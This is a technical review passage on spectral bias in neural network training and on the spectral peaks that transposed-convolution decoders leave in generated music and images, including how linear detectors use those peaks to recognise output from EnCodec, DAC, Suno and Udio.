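The activation function affects learning speed because each unit contributes more to some frequencies than to others. Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, work this out for tanh, a smooth step from −1 to 1. The strength of tanh(wx) at frequency k is proportional to 1/sinh(πk/2w), where w is the unit's input weight. With w = 1, a tanh unit is about 560 times weaker at frequency 5 than at frequency 1. A ReLU unit is 25 times weaker, because its spectrum falls as 1/k². This agrees with *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), which states that the kinks in ReLU weaken the bias toward low frequencies. But with w = 5, a tanh unit is only about 7 times weaker, so the size of the weights matters as much as the choice of function.

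Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, tried to remove the bias with a different activation function. Their hat function rises from zero at 0 to a peak of 1, then falls back to zero at 2, and is zero everywhere else. A ReLU unit, by contrast, stays active everywhere to the right of its bend, so correcting the output in one place disturbs it in many others. For units with fixed positions, they prove that the ratio of the fastest to the slowest learning rate stays bounded if the hats are narrowed as their number grows. With ReLU units, the ratio grows as the fourth power of the number of units.

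They then trained networks of 8,000 units on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), using 201 points. The ReLU and tanh networks learned frequency 1 first and frequency 5 last. The hat network did not show this order, but its starting weights were also eight times larger. In a second test, on a function of two variables, the hat network also had a learning rate 15 times higher. The tanh formula shows that larger weights alone can reduce the bias, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of the hat shape. The proof supports the claim better, although it covers only networks whose units stay in place.

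The hat function does not enlarge the set of functions that a network can represent, since

hat(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(x − 2).

A ReLU network with three times as many units can copy any network of hat units exactly, so any advantage the hat function has at high frequencies comes from faster training.

Hong and colleagues report that ordinary sine networks also show the bias. In their simplified model, units differ only in position, so every unit is a shifted copy of one sine and can be written as a combination of a single sine and a single cosine. Adding more units therefore does not expand what the network can represent. Hong and colleagues conclude that something else must explain the success of the sine networks that Sitzmann and co-authors introduced in 2020.

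### Changing the inputs

In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains* (2020), Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues tested the sine and cosine encoding of positions from the previous section without changing the network itself. In the kernel account, the encoding gives the network a range of frequencies that it can learn quickly, and the designer can widen that range by choosing higher-frequency sines. In their experiments, plain networks failed to learn high frequencies, while networks with the encoding succeeded on tasks from computer vision and graphics. Combette and colleagues showed that an encoding centred on a high frequency can reverse the usual order, in which networks learn low frequencies first.

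Later work describes the gains more cautiously. *FiRe* (2026) modifies networks with periodic activation functions and fits them to images. It finds an improvement concentrated at high frequencies, but presents this as faster convergence during the short training runs usual in the field and does not claim that the bias would be smaller after long training. A comparison after a short, fixed amount of training cannot show whether a network has lost the bias or only learns frequencies faster in the same order.

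The shape of the data has a similar effect to an encoding. Rahaman and colleagues placed 1,000 points on a closed curve in the plane, either a circle or a flower with 4, 10 or 16 petals. The target was a sum of waves that complete 20 to 200 cycles along the curve. More petals made the high frequencies easier to learn and reduced the final error. A function can vary quickly along the curve while varying slowly across the plane, as on the zigzag road in the previous section.

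Similarly, the network learned random labels faster when the inputs were MNIST digits rebuilt by an autoencoder with a 64-number code than when they were lists of 64 random numbers padded with zeros. Both sets of inputs vary along about 64 dimensions, but the digits lie on a curved surface and the padded lists on a flat one.

How quickly a network learns high frequencies also depends on the density of the data. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes how theorists extended the proofs of spectral bias from evenly spread inputs to uneven ones. According to Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, this work found that networks learn faster where examples are dense, so during training the function has higher frequencies in those regions than in sparser ones.

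### Changing the optimiser

In the kernel account, learning speed is proportional to the eigenvalue λ only for ordinary gradient descent. Other optimisers rescale the gradient before they use it, and this can change the relation. Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, calculate how. The Levenberg–Marquardt method, which uses an estimate of how the loss curves in every direction, gives a rate of

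λ / (λ + μ),

where μ is a constant that the user chooses. For two patterns with eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, gradient descent learns the first 10,000 times faster. With μ = 0.0001, the two rates become 0.9999 and 0.5, so the difference is only a factor of two. As μ goes to zero, the method turns into the Gauss–Newton method, which learns all patterns at the same rate. For numerical reasons, Gauss–Newton has to ignore eigenvalues below a small cutoff, so it never learns the patterns that belong to them. These are usually the highest frequencies.

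Jiang and colleagues confirmed this with a small network of 80 hidden units, trained on a sum of three sines sampled at 100 points. With Gauss–Newton, the errors at the first ten frequencies fell at nearly the same rate. Levenberg–Marquardt's results were between those of Gauss–Newton and gradient descent. The advantage ended once the network left the early phase of training, when its kernel stays almost constant.

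The same methods often gave worse results on new data. A small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) was trained on addition with wrap-around, as on a clock face. It reached 45 per cent accuracy on unseen sums with a version of Gauss–Newton and 100 per cent with Adam. On MNIST, Levenberg–Marquardt also finished with lower test accuracy. This gap disappeared when the researchers used Levenberg–Marquardt for the first 2,000 steps and then switched to a version of Adam for 20,000 more. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these methods keep the network close to its starting point, where it does not learn useful features. If so, the poor results would not prove that the low-to-high order itself helps a network generalise.

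Adam rescales each weight separately, without accounting for how weights interact, so it changes the order much less. Rahaman and colleagues used Adam in their sine experiment and still found that the network learned low frequencies first. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) argues the same about Adam and Muon, a newer optimiser, because both use the gradient without curvature information.

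Curvature information does not always remove the bias. The review by Xu, Zhang and Cai reports that researchers also found it with L-BFGS and other quasi-Newton methods, which may behave differently from Gauss–Newton because they estimate the curvature from earlier steps instead of computing it. The review also reports that many network structures and loss functions lead to learning from low to high frequencies, so this order holds for most ordinary choices, although some special ones remove it.

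### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and correlated inputs

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) change the architecture more radically. In an ordinary network, each connection multiplies its input by a weight, and the activation functions are fixed. In a KAN, each connection instead applies its own learned function of one variable, and the units only add up the results. Designers usually build these functions from short bumps that, like the hat function, are zero outside a small interval.

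*A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) reports that shallow KANs learned high frequencies within a few training steps, while ordinary networks did not. But the KANs also had a more sharply curved loss, which can make training unstable. Too fine a grid of bumps can also make the network more sensitive to noise.

Zeng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting*, note that the theory behind this advantage assumes independent inputs. In forecasting, the inputs are recent values of the same series, so neighbouring inputs are correlated. Zeng et al. derive two bounds on the ratio between the fastest and slowest learning rates, and both grow with this correlation. The derivation is approximate because the exact result depends on more than the correlations.

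To test the prediction, the researchers generated artificial series with a correlation parameter between 0.1 and 0.8. The target was the sum of a slow sine of the inputs' average and two faster sines of a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights 1, −2, 1 repeated. As the correlation rose, the error on the slow sine stayed small, while the errors on the faster sines grew quickly. With 15 inputs, the network barely learned the faster sines. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

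However, the slow and fast sines also depend on different directions in the input space. With three inputs and a parameter of 0.1, the data vary 1.3 times as much along the average as along the alternating combination, after scaling both to unit length. At 0.8, they vary 17 times as much. The KAN was therefore slow to learn functions of a direction in which its inputs barely changed. This resembles the principal-component effect that Hacohen and Weinshall proved for linear networks, and it does not require the network to have a bias toward slow functions.

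Zeng and colleagues then applied a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the inputs as a sum of cosine patterns, and rescaled each result to the same variance. The errors became small at all three frequencies and almost independent of the correlation, which they take as evidence that correlated inputs had caused the bias. But for three inputs, the patterns of the standard transform are proportional to (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Two of these are exactly the combinations that define the target, and this is also true for the longer inputs of 6 and 15 values. After the transform, the target is a sum of functions of single inputs, which is the form that one layer of a KAN computes. The improvement may therefore come as much from these convenient inputs as from removing the correlation. Better evidence is that the error grew with correlation when the network was trained on the original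 inputs.

### An equation where frequency does not explain the errors

Spectral bias does not explain all of a network's errors. Heinlein and Taraz (2026), in *The Error of Deep Operator Networks Is the Sum of Its Parts*, studied networks that predict how a physical system evolves from its starting state. One part of such a network supplies a set of basic shapes, and the other, the branch network, calculates how much of each shape the answer contains. The researchers replaced the learned shapes with the principal patterns of the training solutions, which they call modes. For each mode, the branch network then has to learn a function from the starting state to the amount of that mode, so its error splits into one part per mode.

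They first tested the effect of frequency on artificial data. When all modes counted about equally in the loss, modes with low-frequency functions ended with smaller errors, regardless of their order. When the loss weighted the first mode 55 times as heavily as the fifth, the network eventually learned high-frequency functions that had a large weight. This differs from Rahaman's test with rising amplitudes because a larger weight in the loss speeds up the learning of a pattern, while a larger amplitude only increases its starting error.

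The next experiments used three physical equations. For the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves, modes whose functions had higher estimated frequencies had larger errors. For the advection–diffusion equation, which describes a substance that drifts and spreads, the estimated frequencies hardly varied between modes. The error on unseen starting states was also about the same for every mode, and the network had overfitted, meaning it did much better on its training data.

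Heinlein and Taraz do not rule out spectral bias here, since their frequency estimates are rough and cannot be compared between equations. As another possible cause, they suggest that the network may be able to memorise the training data, because the solutions of this equation contain exactly 20 modes, as many as the network can output. They leave this idea to future work. A large error on a component is therefore not enough to show that the network learned it late. The researcher also has to measure the component's frequency and check whether the error is already present on the training data.

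The optimiser also affected these results. Gradient descent noticeably reduced the error for only about ten modes, compared with about 30 for Adam. Gradient descent barely reduced the error for the others because modes with little variance contribute little to the gradient.

### Architecture, optimiser or data

Which frequencies a network learns last depends on its architecture, its training inputs and the optimiser together. In the kernel account, the architecture and the training inputs determine the eigenvalues, and the optimiser determines how learning speed depends on them. The experimental results are consistent with this account, since hat units, flower-shaped data and Gauss–Newton training each weakened or removed the low-to-high order. An encoding counts as part of the data if a researcher applies it beforehand and as part of the architecture if it is the network's first layer, although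 the calculation is the same.

Networks of ReLU or tanh units trained with gradient descent or Adam on unencoded, low-dimensional inputs are common, and they will probably learn low frequencies before high ones. But if a frequency is missing from a network's output because it is learned last, longer training should shrink the gap, and two networks with the same architecture could have gaps of different sizes. Slow learning is therefore a poor basis for identifying an architecture from its output.

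Nearly all of these experiments concern function frequency, and they do not by themselves predict which details of an image a network will learn last. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues provide a partial link with a CIFAR-10 experiment in which the wave in the labels depended on how strongly a picture contained a particular stripe pattern. Classifiers learned the wave most readily when the stripes had a low but nonzero signal frequency. The researchers suggest that this may be because photographs contain more low-frequency content, which could give the network denser examples or larger inputs in those directions, or because convolutional layers favour low frequencies whatever the data. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Repeating it on photographs with low and high signal frequencies swapped, as Khayatkhoei and Elgammal did for generators, would help to separate the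 effect of the data from that of the architecture.

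## Music generators: spectral peaks predicted from the layers and tested by retraining

Spectral peaks are a better candidate for a stable trace than frequencies that networks learn slowly, because the layers determine the peaks' possible positions before training begins. Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, calculated these positions for music generators and tested the result by training one network four times. Their code comes from Deezer, a music streaming company that screens uploads for generated songs.

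Many music generators end with the decoder of an audio autoencoder, such as EnCodec. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022) introduced EnCodec and reports that its version for audio with 48,000 samples a second uses 150 steps of code a second. The decoder therefore has to make the signal 320 times longer, which it does with four transposed convolutions, often called deconvolutions.

### Why inserting zeros copies the spectrum

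A transposed convolution multiplies its whole filter by each input value in turn. It writes each set of products r positions after the previous one, where r is the stride, and adds them where they overlap. With a stride of 2, the filter (a, b, c) turns the input (x₀, x₁) into

a·x₀, b·x₀, c·x₀ + a·x₁, b·x₁, c·x₁.

Applying an ordinary convolution with the same filter to x₀, 0, x₁, 0 gives the same five numbers. A transposed convolution is therefore the same as inserting r − 1 zeros after every value and then applying an ordinary convolution.

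The effect of the zeros on the spectrum follows from the formula for the Fourier transform. Let s be a signal of N values, taken f_s times a second, and let v be the longer signal with the zeros, which has rN values. The zeros add nothing to the sum, and value n of s now stands at position rn, so the transform of v is

V(k) = Σ s(n) · e^(−2πi·rnk/(rN)) = Σ s(n) · e^(−2πi·nk/N), summed over n from 0 to N−1.

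The last expression is the transform of s, except that k now runs up to rN − 1 instead of N − 1. Raising k by N multiplies each term by e^(−2πi·n), which equals 1, so the values repeat every N steps. The spectrum of v therefore consists of r copies of the spectrum of s, spaced f_s hertz apart. Afchar and colleagues obtain the same result with continuous signals.

For example, the eight-sample cosine from the first section has a transform of 4 at k = 1 and k = 7. Inserting a zero after each sample gives 16 values, whose transform is 4 at k = 1, 7, 9 and 15. The entries at 1 and 15 belong to the original slow wave, and those at 7 and 9 belong to a new, equally strong wave with seven cycles. The 16 values are exactly half of one wave plus half of the other, and the two cancel at each inserted zero.

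### How a constant becomes a row of peaks

A constant signal has all its energy at frequency zero. If a layer with a stride of 2 inserts zeros into a row of ones, the result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is a constant of ½ plus a wave that alternates between +½ and −½. The wave adds a second peak at the new Nyquist limit. In general, a layer with stride r and input sampling rate f_s turns a constant into peaks at 0, f_s, 2f_s and so on, up to the new limit of r·f_s/2. A stride of 8 therefore produces five peaks.

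Copies of other frequencies also appear, but the constant matters most because it is usually large and always at the same frequency. Music has most of its energy at low frequencies, and the layers inside a decoder add constants through their offsets and activation functions. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works out what a ReLU does to a sine wave of height 1. The wave averages zero, but the output averages 1/π, about 0.32.

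An experiment in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) supports this explanation. They fed white noise into Demucs, a network that separates a song into its instruments, while its weights were still random. The output contained steady tones at fixed frequencies. When they removed the offsets from the network and the ReLUs from its first layer, the tones became much weaker, although the transposed convolutions remained.

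### Four layers and 161 peaks

In a decoder with several of these layers, each layer copies every peak in its input, including the copies made by earlier layers. EnCodec's decoder has four, with strides of 8, 5, 4 and 2.

| Layer | Stride | Values per second after the layer | Peaks from 0 Hz to the Nyquist limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1,200 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6,000 | 21 |
| 3 | 4 | 24,000 | 81 |
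| 4 | 2 | 48,000 | 161 |

The strides multiply to 320, and 48,000 divided by 320 is 150, so the 161 possible peaks lie 150 Hz apart, from 0 to 24,000 Hz. The version of EnCodec for 24,000 samples a second, which uses 75 steps of code a second, also has 161 possible peaks, but they lie 75 Hz apart.

Afchar and colleagues checked this inside EnCodec by plotting the average spectrum of the signal after each layer. Peaks appeared at the predicted positions, and later layers preserved the peaks from earlier ones. Each layer can also add a new constant, which makes the pattern nested. Constants that enter at the second, third and fourth layers produce peaks at multiples of 1,200, 6,000 and 24,000 Hz, which coincide with existing peaks.

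The researchers suggest that such a pattern could identify the stride of every layer if the early peaks survive, but the peak positions give only the number of code steps the decoder reads per second. A decoder with the same strides in the opposite order, 2, 4, 5 and 8, would have exactly the same 161 positions. Any information about the individual strides lies in the peaks' relative heights, which also depend on the learned weights.

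### Checkerboard artifacts

Researchers knew this effect from images before they studied it in music. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes it as uneven overlap. If a layer has a stride of 2 and a filter with three weights, a, b and c, neighbouring placements of the filter overlap at every second position. For a constant input of 1, the outputs alternate between a + c and b, which gives 2, 1, 2, 1 if all the weights are 1. In an image, the unevenness occurs both across and down, and the two patterns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others and a faint chequerboard appears.

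In the published reviews of Afchar and colleagues' paper, the reviewers disagreed about how new its explanation was. One asked whether overlap and copying of the spectrum were the same phenomenon, described in time and in frequency. The example shows that they are. The sequence 2, 1, 2, 1 is a constant of 1.5 plus a wave alternating between +0.5 and −0.5. Inserting zeros into the constant input gives two components of ½, one at frequency zero and one at the Nyquist limit. The filter multiplies the first by 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the second by 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which again gives 1.5 and 0.5.

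Another reviewer recommended rejection, objecting to the word "proof" and noting that earlier work had already explained checkerboard artifacts. The other three recommended acceptance. According to the summary of the reviews, the novelty was in using the effect to detect generated music.

A filter whose length is a multiple of the stride overlaps evenly, but its output can still be uneven. With four weights a, b, c and d and a stride of 2, the outputs alternate between a + c and b + d, which differ unless the weights happen to balance. Odena and colleagues report that networks with even overlap often learn filters that cause similar but milder patterns.

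### Which filters remove the peaks

The filter applied after the zeros are inserted removes a peak only if the filter's spectrum is zero at that frequency. Like Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, Afchar and colleagues argue that a filter of 3, 5 or 7 weights cannot isolate a narrow band, so it is unlikely to erase the peaks. They name one exception, a filter that is as long as the stride and has equal weights, which removes every peak except the one at 0 Hz.

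Counting the zeros in a filter's spectrum explains this exception. The spectrum of a filter with m weights is a polynomial of degree m − 1 in z = e^(−2πi·f/F), where f is the frequency and F the new sampling rate, so it has at most m − 1 zeros. A layer with stride r makes r − 1 unwanted copies of a constant input, counting mirror images, and the filter needs a zero at each copy's frequency to remove it. A filter with fewer than r weights therefore can't remove them all, and a filter with exactly r weights can do so only if all its weights are equal. A longer filter can remove them with unequal weights. *Super-Resolution using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts* (Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya, 2018) restates for this case an older signal-processing result that a filter leaves no periodic pattern exactly when it is equivalent to the equal-weight filter of length r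 followed by another filter.

The filters in audio decoders are usually long enough to avoid the peaks. In the versions of EnCodec and DAC that Gu and colleagues trained, layers with a stride of 8 have filters of 16 weights, and layers with a stride of 2 have filters of 4. For a stride of 8, a constant input produces no peaks if eight sums, each of two weights, are equal. This gives seven equations for 16 weights, which leaves nine weights free. Filter length therefore does not explain why such layers keep their peaks, and the cause has to lie in training. Random starting weights almost never satisfy the equations, and training has to move the weights towards satisfying them while also optimizing for other goals. According to Odena and colleagues, avoiding the pattern restricts the filters considerably, and in practice it is hard for networks to avoid it completely.

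The loss also seems to matter. Sugawara and colleagues trained networks to enlarge small images and found weaker chequerboards with a squared-error loss than with one that compared images using another network's features. They also found that an equal-weight filter placed after the upsampling layer removed the pattern completely, even in an already trained network.

The peaks are therefore not a strict limit on what these decoders can represent, although Afchar and colleagues conclude that better training or data seem unable to remove them. Their derivation shows where peaks can appear and why they are likely, but it does not rule out weights that remove them.

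### Training the same decoder four times

Afchar and colleagues tested whether the peaks depend on the architecture alone by training DAC, another open-source audio autoencoder, four times with the same configuration. Two runs used FMA, an open collection of music, with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the course of training. The other two used different collections, MTAT and MTG-Jamendo. They then passed real songs through each trained autoencoder and measured the spectrum of the output.

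A single moment of music contains many strong frequencies, so they averaged the spectrum over the whole track. Notes change during a song and largely average out, whereas the peaks stay in place. They then subtracted the lowest values within a sliding window of frequencies, which removes the smooth shape of the spectrum and leaves whatever rises above it. They kept only frequencies from about 5,000 to 16,000 Hz, because melodies dominate the lower frequencies and MP3 compression often removes the higher ones. They call the result a fingerprint. The range matters, since *How Much AI Is in This Track?* (2026), which examined only frequencies below 5,000 Hz and smoothed the curves, found broad differences between real and generated sound instead of narrow peaks.

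The peaks were in the same places in all four versions of DAC, and their heights differed slightly. This is expected from the derivation, since the strides fix the positions while the weights affect the heights. The MTAT recordings are sampled at 16,000 Hz, so the version trained on them can only be compared with the others below 8,000 Hz. One reviewer also asked whether MTAT and MTG-Jamendo share songs, which would weaken the test of training on different data.

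The result is good evidence that neither the seed nor the choice of music determines where the peaks are. The peaks remained in all four runs, which also supports the view that training rarely removes them. But all four runs used the same recipe, including the same loss, so we can't tell from them how much the architecture affects the peaks' heights and how much the training objective does. Retraining DAC with different strides would have been a more demanding test of the derivation, because the peaks should then move to positions that could be calculated beforehand.

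### A detector with one weight per frequency

Afchar and colleagues used the fingerprint to build a detector. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies the fingerprint's value at each frequency by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability that the track is generated. The detector has about 10,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards, and plotting them shows which frequencies count as evidence.

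The experiment on the open models follows the design in Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*. Each real song is paired with a copy that has passed through an autoencoder and is stored at the same bitrate. The two contain the same music in the same file format, so a detector can separate them only by what the autoencoder changed. The linear detector correctly classified 99.87 per cent of the real songs, 99.68 per cent of the copies from DAC, 99.81 per cent from EnCodec and 99.97 per cent from a third model, Musika!. These scores are about equal to those of a convolutional network in the earlier study.

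That study also tested its network, trained only on autoencoded songs, on music generated from text prompts. The network correctly classified 99.9 per cent of 2,500 snippets from MusicGen, which uses EnCodec. The decoder therefore leaves traces in newly generated music as well as in copies of real songs. A network trained on a single autoencoder usually recognised songs processed by the same autoencoder at other settings, but scored close to zero on different families of autoencoder. It apparently classified a song as real whenever it did not detect the traces it had been trained on.

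### Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio are commercial services that generate whole songs, and their architectures are secret. Afchar and colleagues used generated songs from the data set in *SONICS* (Rahman, Paul and colleagues, 2024). They trained the linear detector on Suno v3.5 and Udio 130, then tested it on these and on three versions it had not seen. The table gives the percentage of generated songs that it recognised, next to the scores of SpecTTTra-α, the best network in *SONICS*, which has about 20 million weights.

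| Generator | In the training set | Linear detector | SpecTTTra-α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v3.5 | yes | 100.00 | 100 |
| Suno v3 | no | 100.00 | 99 |
| Suno v2 | no | 99.90 | 78 |
| Udio 130 | yes | 100.00 | 100 |
| Udio 32 | no | 39.83 | 96 |

Both systems passed at least 99 per cent of real songs. The two columns are not strictly comparable because copyright prevented Rahman and colleagues from sharing their real songs, so Afchar and colleagues used songs from FMA instead.

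This substitution also weakens the experiment, because the real and generated songs now came from different sources and could differ in genre, file format or processing, which the paired design had excluded. A detector could score 100 per cent by learning these differences. The failure on Udio 32 is some evidence against this, since a detector that had only learned to recognise songs from SONICS should have recognised the Udio 32 songs too.

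The scores on the older Suno versions are consistent with Suno having kept the same decoder, or one with very similar strides, from v2 to v3.5, but nobody outside Suno can inspect the decoder to confirm this. The larger SpecTTTra-α network recognised only 78 per cent of the v2 songs, so the linear detector seems to rely on something that changed less between versions than the features SpecTTTra-α learned. The linear detector's weights show clear, regular peaks for Suno, DAC and EnCodec. The pattern is blurrier for the other models, but the detector works well on them too, so a high score does not prove that it uses the predicted peaks.

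### Why the detector failed on Udio 32

The numbers in the Udio version names are song lengths in seconds. Afchar and colleagues suspect that Udio changed its architecture between the two versions. Different strides would move the peaks, and a linear detector with a fixed weight for each frequency would then weight the wrong frequencies.

A complete change would perhaps have given a score near zero, as it did between different families of autoencoder. A score of about 40 per cent could mean that some peaks coincide. For example, decoders that read 50 and 75 steps of code a second both have possible peaks at every multiple of 150 Hz. It could also mean that the peaks stayed in the same positions but changed in height. The published results do not distinguish between the two.

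The shorter songs are a less likely cause, even though averaging over 32 seconds instead of 130 leaves more of the melody in the fingerprint. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) later trained the same kind of detector on only 30 seconds of each song in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, and still obtained near-perfect results on unmodified songs from Suno and another Udio version.

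People also struggled to recognise Udio 32. Three listeners in Rahman and colleagues' study, judging 25-second clips, recognised 23 per cent of its songs, compared with 82 per cent for Suno v3.5. SpecTTTra-α recognised 96 per cent of the Udio 32 songs, which Afchar and colleagues take as a hint that the songs contain traces other than the peaks. This is possible, but the score came from 120-second windows, and Rahman and colleagues padded shorter songs with zeros. Each Udio 32 song therefore came with almost a minute and a half of silence, which may have given it away. On five-second clips, which need no padding, the same network recognised only 26 per cent. ViT, another network that received the long windows, recognised 53 per cent, so the silence did not help every network.

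Peaks at the positions of a known decoder are strong evidence that a song passed through a decoder of that kind, but their absence does not show that people made the song. The peaks are also easy to move. Playing a song 5 per cent faster moves a peak from 9,000 to 9,450 Hz and widens the spacing between peaks from 150 to 157.5 Hz. The earlier convolutional detector recognised only 1 to 3 per cent of songs from EnCodec and DAC after random pitch shifts of up to two semitones.

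### Activations, skip connections and interpolation

Afchar and colleagues' derivation covers zero insertion and the filter that follows it. They do not derive how activation functions, skip connections (links that carry a signal past some of the layers) and normalisation affect the peaks, and rely on their experiments for these cases.

The layers largely determine the positions of the peaks, but not their heights. Ordinary convolutions and activation functions treat every position alike, so if their input repeats every p samples, so does their output. A transposed convolution with stride r turns this into a signal that repeats every r·p samples. If the code is the same at every step, the four transposed convolutions in EnCodec's decoder therefore produce a sound that repeats every 320 samples and contains only multiples of 150 Hz, regardless of the weights or the number of skip connections.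 An activation function can raise or lower these peaks, but it cannot create one at another frequency, such as 1,000 Hz. Real code varies from step to step, so this argument applies exactly only to the steady part of the signal. Normalisation may shrink that part, and the peaks with it.

Gu and colleagues note that activation functions also cause aliasing in audio decoders. The frequencies of the resulting false tones change with the note, so the tones blur in an average over a whole song and do not form a fixed row of peaks.

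Afchar and colleagues' conclusion that their result is unchanged for linear interpolation is harder to accept. Linear interpolation fills the gaps with values on a straight line between neighbours, which, as they note, is equivalent to inserting zeros and applying a triangular filter. For a stride of 2 that filter is (½, 1, ½), which turns 1, 0, 1, 0 back into a row of ones. The filter's spectrum is zero at exactly the frequencies where the copies of the constant appear, so the row of peaks that comes from the constant disappears, though copies of other frequencies can survive. The same holds for nearest-neighbour interpolation, which repeats each value and is the equal-weight filter from their own exception.

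When Pons and colleagues trained versions of Demucs with different upsampling layers, the versions with transposed convolutions still produced audible tones after training, as predicted, especially in silent passages and on unfamiliar sounds. The versions with interpolation did not, but they separated instruments slightly less well, scoring 5.17 decibels with nearest-neighbour and 4.62 with linear interpolation, against 5.35 with transposed convolutions. Odena and colleagues found that interpolation also removed chequerboard patterns from generated images.

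Gu and colleagues sent pure test tones through untrained layers and compared the energy at false and true frequencies. On average, the energy at false frequencies was 21.7 decibels lower for transposed convolutions, 25.9 for nearest-neighbour interpolation and 48.1 for linear interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation is only slightly better than transposed convolutions on this measure because the test signals are notes, whose copies lie away from the zeros of the filter.

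The row of peaks thus comes from transposed convolutions, a type of layer that many decoders contain. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) found the same kind of ripple in generated music and made it easier to see by taking the Fourier transform of the spectrum. Other decoders calculate a spectrum for each short stretch of sound and convert it into a waveform with a fixed inverse transform. Vocos, which Gu and colleagues use as a reference, works this way and needs no transposed convolutions, so the derivation predicts no such peaks in its output.

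## Image generators: experiments that replace one layer at a time

Studies of image generators have focused on the high-frequency tail, the part of the power spectrum just below the Nyquist limit. Around 2020, several research groups found that images from convolutional generators have the wrong amount of energy there, and some concluded that such networks could not avoid the error. Later experiments tested this conclusion by changing only one component of a generator.

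### Two explanations for the wrong tail

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, trained four generative adversarial networks (GANs) on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In a GAN, a discriminator judges the generator's images during training. All four generators enlarged their images with transposed convolutions, and none matched the average spectrum of the photographs at high frequencies. Durall and colleagues concluded that the usual upsampling methods prevent such networks from reproducing the spectra of their training data, whatever the rest of the architecture.

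The paper isolated the effect of upsampling with an autoencoder that shrinks a photograph by a factor of two and restores it with a single upsampling layer. With a transposed convolution, the output had too much energy at high frequencies, because inserting zeros copies low frequencies there. With interpolation and a learned 3 × 3 filter, it had too little, because interpolation smooths the image. The paper then added a loss that compared the average spectra of real and rebuilt images. With this loss, one or three 3 × 3 filters after the upsampling layer did not correct the spectrum, but three 5 × 5 filters greatly reduced the error. This suggests that a slightly larger decoder with a different loss can come close to the real spectrum, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to reproduce it.

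Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, compared photographs with images from five generators, including StyleGAN and StyleGAN2. They described the tail of each spectrum with the formula

c(k) ≈ b₁ · (k/0.75)^b₂, for k from 0.75 to 1,

where c(k) is the average size of the Fourier coefficients at frequency k, and k = 1 is the highest frequency in the image. In photographs of 1024 × 1024 pixels, c(k) fell roughly as k^−4 at first and levelled off near the end. In the generated images it fell more slowly than k^−1. StyleGAN2 was an exception, but its curve also flattened when the researchers started the fit at a higher frequency.

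On this scale, k = 1 is the corner of the two-dimensional spectrum, which represents a single pattern, a chequerboard in which every pixel differs from its four neighbours. Horizontal and vertical waves go no higher than k = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The region above 0.75 therefore contains only waves that run more or less diagonally, about 15 per cent of all the waves in the image. Close to k = 1, a faint chequerboard can bend the curve upwards.

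Dzanic and colleagues doubted that upsampling was the cause, since it did not necessarily change how fast the spectrum decays. They also trained one of the generators further, with and without regularization (a penalty that discourages overfitting), and found almost no difference in the spectrum's tail. They thought a more likely cause was the small filters analysed by Khayatkhoei and Elgammal, which cannot adjust one frequency without changing its neighbours. Khayatkhoei and Elgammal also trained StyleGAN2 on images of fractal snowflakes, which have strong fine detail by design, and it still matched the low frequencies much better than the high ones.

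Changing the upsampling method while keeping the learned filters the same size can distinguish between the two explanations. The high-frequency tail of the spectrum should improve if upsampling causes the error and stay wrong if small filters do.

### StyleGAN with three upsampling methods

*Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) describes a different trace. The average spectra of images from StyleGAN and three other GANs contained a grid of bright points, which are spectral peaks in two dimensions. To find out whether upsampling caused them, Frank and colleagues trained StyleGAN three times on 256 × 256 pixel photographs of bedrooms, with a different upsampling method each time. The first version enlarged images by copying each pixel to its neighbours. The second used StyleGAN's standard method, which copies pixels and then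 applies a smoothing filter with weights 1, 2, 1. The third used a wider filter with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

In the earlier example of zero insertion, a wave with one cycle in 16 values gained an equally strong false copy with seven cycles. If the layer copies pixels instead, the calculated height of the false copy falls to 20 per cent of the true wave's. Adding the 1, 2, 1 filter after copying reduces it to 0.8 per cent, and using the wider filter instead reduces it to 0.03 per cent.

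The average spectra became smoother as the filter grew wider. Frank and colleagues also measured how well a linear classifier could separate the generated images from real ones. The table gives its accuracy in per cent; random guessing would score 50.

| Upsampling method | Classifier that sees pixels | Classifier that sees the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Copying pixels | 74.77 | 98.24 |
| Copying, then 1, 2, 1 | 62.13 | 85.96 |
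| Copying, then 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 52.64 | 84.20 |

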